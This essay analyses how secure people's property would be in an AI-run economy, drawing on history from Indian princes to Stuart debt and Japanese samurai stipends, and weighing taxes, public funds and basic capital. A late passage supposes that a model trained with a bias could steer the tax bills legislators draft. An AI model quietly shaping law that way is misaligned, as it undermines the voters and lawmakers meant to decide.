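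The colonists in Tasmania feared attacks with spears and fire, but they didn't fear losing their land titles. They held their land by grant from the British Crown, which didn't recognise Aboriginal ownership, so dispossessing Aboriginal people set no precedent for dispossessing colonists. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind this kind of boundary between groups, and in Tasmania both groups were human.

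India is better evidence for Assadi's argument. The British left hundreds of Indian princes in place, and he notes that some of them kept their lands until 1948. Fear was part of the reason. In the decade before the great rebellion of 1857, the British annexed several princely states, including Jhansi and Awadh. Many of the people they had dispossessed joined the rebellion, and in 1858 Queen Victoria promised the remaining princes that Britain would respect their rights. But the British feared another rebellion, not the loss of their own estates in England. The princes were also useful, since they governed about a quarter of the population at little cost to Britain. Assadi likewise says that the Aztec royal family survived under Spanish rule because it made Mexico easier to run.

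After India's independence in 1947, the princes gave up their states in return for yearly payments that the constitution guaranteed. They became more like human retirees in an AI-run economy, because they no longer governed anything. In 1971 India's parliament ended the payments by amending the constitution, much as Assadi imagines 49 states doing to Alaska. The seizure was partial, since the princes kept many of their palaces and private fortunes.

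By 1973 the Indian state had also nationalised general insurance and the coal mines, and in 1978 parliament removed property from the constitution's list of fundamental rights. Mine owners would have been wrong to think of the princes as a special case. But the same government wanted both the princes' payments and the mines, and would probably have taken the mines even if it had left the princes alone. Most of the voters who had elected it owned too little to worry that their own property would be taken next.

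## Changing the law: taxes, redistribution and political power

In 1971, India's parliament lawfully ended the government's payments to the princes by amending the constitution. A treasury that followed the law perfectly would have paid the princes until the amendment took effect and then stopped. AI systems that enforced the law without fail would not protect owners from this kind of loss, and would make owners depend more heavily on whoever writes the law.

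### Lawful ways to lose property

Taxes are the most familiar legal way to redistribute property. The American constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property for public use, but courts don't normally count a tax as a taking. After 20 years, even a wealth tax of 2% a year leaves an owner with about a third less than she would otherwise have had.

In a compulsory purchase, the state pays the owner, usually the market price, but an owner who would never have sold at that price still has to give up the property. In 2005 the United States Supreme Court allowed the city of New London, Connecticut, to take people's homes for a private development because the city expected it to bring jobs and tax revenue. The project fell through, and the land stood empty for years. A city could make a similar argument for taking homes to build a data centre.

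Inflation can reduce the value of people's wealth without changing their legal title to it. Suppose a man holds £100,000 of government bonds and prices rise by 10% a year for ten years. The government pays him everything it owes on time, but his £100,000 then buys what about £39,000 bought at the start. Shareholders are better protected than bondholders, because companies can raise their prices too.

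Legislators can also change what people can own. Landowners once claimed all the air above their fields. After the invention of aircraft, Congress opened the upper air to the public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court said the old doctrine had no place in the modern world. The AI rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would be another such change, because developers own their systems today and would lose at least part of that ownership.

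### A land tax the resident can't pay

The nineteenth-century American writer Henry George wanted to replace other taxes with a single tax on the rental value of land, excluding buildings. Many economists like the idea because nobody can avoid the tax by producing less land. The tax on a site depends on what it could earn in its most profitable use, regardless of who lives there. In an AI-run economy, that use might be computing.

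Suppose a woman owns a small house outright and lives on £40,000 a year in dividends. The site has room for 200 server racks, and a data-centre company would pay £2,000 a year per rack for the land, so its rental value is £400,000 a year. The tax rate determines her yearly bill and, if buyers want a 5% return after tax, the price she could get for the site.

| Tax on the site's rental value | Yearly bill | Price of the site |
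|---|---|---|
| 5% | £20,000 | £7.6 million |
| 20% | £80,000 | £6.4 million |
| 100% | £400,000 | Nothing |

At a tax rate of 5%, a homeowner can stay in her house, though the tax takes half her income. At 20% she has to leave, but she is rich when she does. At 100% she has to leave with nothing, even though she legally owned the house until she gave it up. A tax on raw materials could go further, because people's bodies contain carbon that others might want to use.

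She would be safer if most of her wealth were in an index fund. If her dividends and the site's rental value both grew by 20% a year, a tax bill she can pay now would stay affordable. The tax is most dangerous to people whose house is nearly all they own.

Fear of setting a precedent does little to protect her here. The data-centre company would pay the same £400,000 and could still make a profit, so it has no reason to see the tax as a threat. Only less efficient AI systems, which might one day be unable to pay for their own sites, would have reason to oppose it.

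Legislators know how to soften such taxes. Many American states let older homeowners postpone part of their property tax until they sell or die. By 1978, rising house prices in California had pushed up the tax bills of people whose incomes hadn't risen. That year the state's voters limited increases in a home's taxable value to 2% a year until it changes hands. The woman in the example could expect similar help as long as people like her had enough political power to get it.

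### Why governments have held back

A government that can change the law can also break a promise not to take property. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe this problem in seventeenth-century England and explain how they think the country solved it.

The early Stuart kings spent more than they received. In 1617 the Crown took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. It covered such gaps by selling land, which reduced its later income, and by forcing people to lend it money. In 1617 James I also borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, but the lenders didn't get their principal back until 1628.

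Some of the Crown's other methods looked more like ordinary government. Its agents had an ancient right to buy goods at well below the market price, and this was worth about £40,000 a year to the Crown in the 1620s. James sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The Crown also sold monopolies in established trades such as soap, so people already in the trade could lose what they had invested. Judges who ruled against the king risked dismissal.

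A ruler who wants to borrow again has some reason to pay his debts. Let D be what he owes, g the yearly benefit of being able to borrow, and r the rate at which he discounts the future. He gains by refusing to pay when

D > g / r

Suppose a king owes £1 million and access to credit is worth £100,000 a year to him. If his discount rate is 5%, future credit is worth £2 million to him today, so he repays. In a war that could cost him his throne, he cares much less about later years. If his discount rate rises to 20%, future credit is worth only £500,000, so he defaults.

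A ruler may also stop paying his lenders if he finds another source of funds. If the new source reduces the yearly benefit of the old lenders' credit from £100,000 to £40,000, their future loans are worth £800,000 to him, which is less than he owes. North and Weingast give two medieval examples. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars, a rich military order, in similar circumstances.

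In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented the wealthy, so the people with the most to lose from a default could veto it. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

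Historians dispute how much of this the Revolution caused. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, summarises the objections that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that neither interest rates nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. He still thinks the Revolution mattered, but credits a different set of reforms. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a later paper with the same main title as North and Weingast's, find that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. North and Weingast's own figures partly support the critics, since the 14% loans came five and six years after the Revolution.

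Even on the favourable reading, lenders took decades to charge the new government low rates. Owners in a rapid transition to an AI-run economy might not have that long to find out whether a new constitutional promise would be kept. North and Weingast also think the Crown's opponents would probably have failed if the king, like those of France and Spain, had had a standing army to put down the first uprising. A government with an AI army would have the same advantage over its opponents.

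### When the revenue comes from machines

States that could tax AI companies would have a source of funds besides their citizens, and one far larger than the Italian merchants who funded Edward I. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, work in government offices and serve in the army, which is partly why governments built schools and extended the vote. People tend to notice elections but overlook this dependence, because every state so far has had it.

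Suppose a government could save £50 billion a year by neglecting schools and hospitals, but people would then earn less and pay 10% less tax. If workers pay £700 billion a year in tax, the government would lose £70 billion in revenue, leaving it £20 billion worse off overall. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and workers pay only £100 billion, it would lose £10 billion in revenue, leaving it £40 billion better off. It would then no longer have a financial reason to maintain these services, although a government that faces elections would still have other reasons to do so.

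This can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone plotting it. Companies replace workers because their competitors do, and governments automate their armies and offices for much the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means. People could still vote but find the laws increasingly hard to understand or challenge.

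They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but have less and less say over the economy. In the other, people can't afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The second could happen even without a land tax, since shareholders still have to buy food and electricity at market prices.

Some evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and free health care. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is wrong to list them with Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty. Both do fit the narrower claim of Kulveit and colleagues that such a state can buy the loyalty of important groups while answering less to its people, and neither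 lets its citizens vote the ruler out.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive large new revenues. *Position* urges governments to pass a "token tax", a charge on the small units of text that AI models process, before they lose their incentive to look after people. Passing it early would help, because people would get used to receiving the money and would defend it. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the tax or spend the revenue on something else.

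### Pensioners and peers

Rich countries already support millions of people who do no paid work. Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend an average of about 8% of national income on public pensions, and Italy spends about twice that share. Britain's state pension began in 1909 and has continued through two world wars and several financial crises. Such pensions have lasted longer than most companies, although governments can cut them, as Greece did repeatedly after 2010.

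Trammell and Ho explain why redistribution through taxes can last even if individual taxpayers would rather not pay. If one rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts and officials who pursue him, and the others keep paying because the same officials would pursue them if they stopped. This arrangement doesn't require the people who receive the money to work. By the same logic, robot owners could support everyone else through gifts and refuse to deal with any owner who stopped giving. Trammell and Ho note that a shock or a new agreement among the owners could end such an arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

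Groups that lose their economic importance sometimes lose their political power too. From the 1870s, cheap imported grain reduced the rents of Britain's great landowners, many of whom sat in the House of Lords. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land, and two years later Parliament took away their power to block such bills. By 1949 the top rate of tax on large estates at death was 80%. Many peers remained rich, but taxes had taken a good deal of their wealth.

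Pensioners have done better, largely because so many voters are pensioners or expect to be. People in an AI-run economy would also control elections as long as they could vote and AI systems could not. That would protect people in general better than large owners, because if most voters owned little, they would have good reason to tax those who owned a lot. A wealthy family could therefore lose its fortune through taxes in a democracy, or the government might seize it if democracy ended.

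### Cash, a public fund or shares of one's own

Several schemes aim to give everyone an income once wages disappear. Under a basic income, the state sends everyone cash. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of state-owned investments that can pay out its returns. With universal basic capital, the state gives each person their own shares, perhaps with limits on selling them. Trammell and Ho rank all three below kill switches in how much control they give citizens over capital, with basic income lowest.

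| Scheme | What a citizen has | Who votes the shares | How a government could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A regular cash payment | Private owners | Cut the payment in the next budget |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A share of the fund's payouts | The state | Spend the returns on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in her own name | The citizen | Tax or cancel the shares |

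People on a basic income can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. If a company moves abroad, the government may lose the tax revenue. A shareholder has a claim to dividends wherever the company goes, which Trammell and Ho count as an advantage of both the public fund and individual shares. But this advantage depends on a court that can enforce the claim, which the Yukos shareholders mostly lack.

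The ranking isn't strict. Fifty million people with a few shares each would find it hard to agree on how to vote, while a public fund could vote on behalf of all of them. A democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively could therefore give citizens more real influence than shares of their own.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment pool since 1982. In 2016, with the state short of money, the governor vetoed about half the sum set aside for the dividend, and each resident got $1,022. In 2017 the state's supreme court held that the legislature had to approve the money every year like any other spending. Residents therefore had no legal right to the dividend, even though the fund itself had never been at risk.

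Russia tried something closer to universal basic capital in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little. Within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled many of the most valuable firms, though later rigged sales contributed as much to this as the vouchers did. A ban on selling the shares would have stopped people from selling them cheaply, but also made them less useful to anyone who needed money at once.

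Anyone who received enough cash could buy shares herself, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should choose for her. One reason is that people who have always lived on wages, and trusted the state to look after them, may out of habit save too little for a world without jobs. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few very rich people with armies of drones, in which case each person's shares would benefit her neighbours too. A large public fund could also invest in private companies that turn small investors away.

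Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in any scheme that runs through the government. People who depend on the state for their whole income can't easily oppose it, since it could stop their payments. Redistribution would then solve an economic problem but worsen the political one. Shares in a citizen's own name reduce this danger but don't remove it, because the state usually has power over the share register. If everyone's shares were on one computer system, the state might be able to cancel a million protesters' holdings as quickly as one protester's.

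### Fortunes that outlived their governments

Some families have stayed rich through many changes of government. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, linked people in Florence in 1427 to taxpayers living there in 2011. In that time the city passed from a republic to the Medici dukes, the Habsburgs, Napoleon, the Italian monarchy, Fascism and a republic again.

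In 1427 Florence, short of money after its wars with Milan, surveyed the property of about 10,000 households. Barone and Mocetti used these records to estimate the average earnings and wealth for each surname. They then found about 800 of the same surnames, belonging to 52,000 taxpayers, in the 2011 records, and tested whether the surnames of the rich in 1427 still belonged to rich people.

People whose surname was at the 90th percentile for earnings in 1427 earn only about 5% more today than those whose surname was at the 10th. The difference is about 12% for wealth in real estate and similar assets. When the researchers shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as strong a link between economic standing in 1427 and today.

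The link is still very weak. Barone and Mocetti estimate an elasticity of 0.02 to 0.03 for wealth, which means that a family ten times as rich as another in 1427 has descendants who are only about 5% to 7% richer. Sharing a surname doesn't prove descent, and errors in matching families probably make the link look weaker than it is. The researchers also had to estimate wealth from the property income in tax records, and they can't show whether any family kept its original property. The same surnames still appear among lawyers, bankers, doctors and goldsmiths more often than chance would predict, so part of the advantage may have passed through professions and connections.

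China is a harsher test because the state deliberately took the property away. Around 1950 the Communists gave landlords' fields to poorer peasants, and during the Cultural Revolution the government also tried to end the old elite's advantage in education. The economist Alberto Alesina and four co-authors found in 2020 that these campaigns made people more equal for a time. Yet the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and his co-authors find signs that the families, despite losing their land, passed on skills, a belief in hard work and ties to relatives.

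Japan's government ended the stipends of an entire class, the samurai, by law. Stipends to these hereditary warriors accounted for about a third of the new national government's spending in the early 1870s. The government introduced conscription in 1873, so it no longer needed samurai to fight. In 1876 it made them exchange their stipends for bonds worth five to 14 years' income. Most of the bonds paid 5% to 7% interest.

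A samurai with a stipend of 100 yen might get a 1,000-yen bond paying 6% in its place, which cut his income to 60 yen. The price of rice roughly doubled by 1880, so that income bought only about 30% as much rice as his stipend had in 1876. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since the samurai lost their stipends three years after the state found other soldiers. But they did get bonds in return, and many found work as officials, teachers and policemen because they could read and write.

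Families in Florence, China and Japan could recover from a loss of property because their skills still earned money. In an AI-run economy, human skills would earn little. If a family lost its shares to a new tax, neither it nor its grandchildren would have an obvious way to earn them back, so the loss could be permanent.

### Taking property for good reasons

In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, Stiefenhofer (2025) wants governments to pay everyone a dividend from AI, tax AI wealth progressively or bring AI-driven industries into public ownership. He appeals to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequality is justified only if it benefits the worst-off. Stiefenhofer argues that leaving ownership as it is fails that test if a few people own the machines and everyone else has lost their wages.

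Taxes and redistribution could move a lot of income in a country like the United States, where the richest 1% of households hold 54% of listed shares and the poorer half hold 1%. If the government taxed all income from those shares at 30% and divided the proceeds equally among households, the average household in the top 1% would lose about 29% of its income from shares. The average household in the poorer half would receive nearly 16 times its previous income from shares, and in an economy without wages this might be most of what it lived on.

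This is a serious failure of security for the rich household, but it may determine whether the poor one has a decent life. Perfectly enforced property rights would have prevented it, but they would also have left half the population with almost nothing in an economy that could easily feed them. A country could therefore do well on property security and badly on living standards, or the reverse.

Training could also bias an AI system towards redistribution. If most legislators used the same model to draft tax bills, and it had been trained to give extra weight to the needs of poor people, elected politicians might pass, and sincerely defend, laws that shrank large fortunes. A model trained to prioritise existing ownership could do more harm, by drafting laws that let shareholders keep every share and left everyone else to live on charity.

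A constitution could treat small holdings differently from large ones, for example by guaranteeing everyone's home and first £1 million and leaving the rest to ordinary politics. The guarantee would have to cover a house as a place to live, however much a data centre would pay for the site. Otherwise, a rise in land prices would push the woman whose house could hold 200 server racks over the limit, even though she had gained nothing she could spend.
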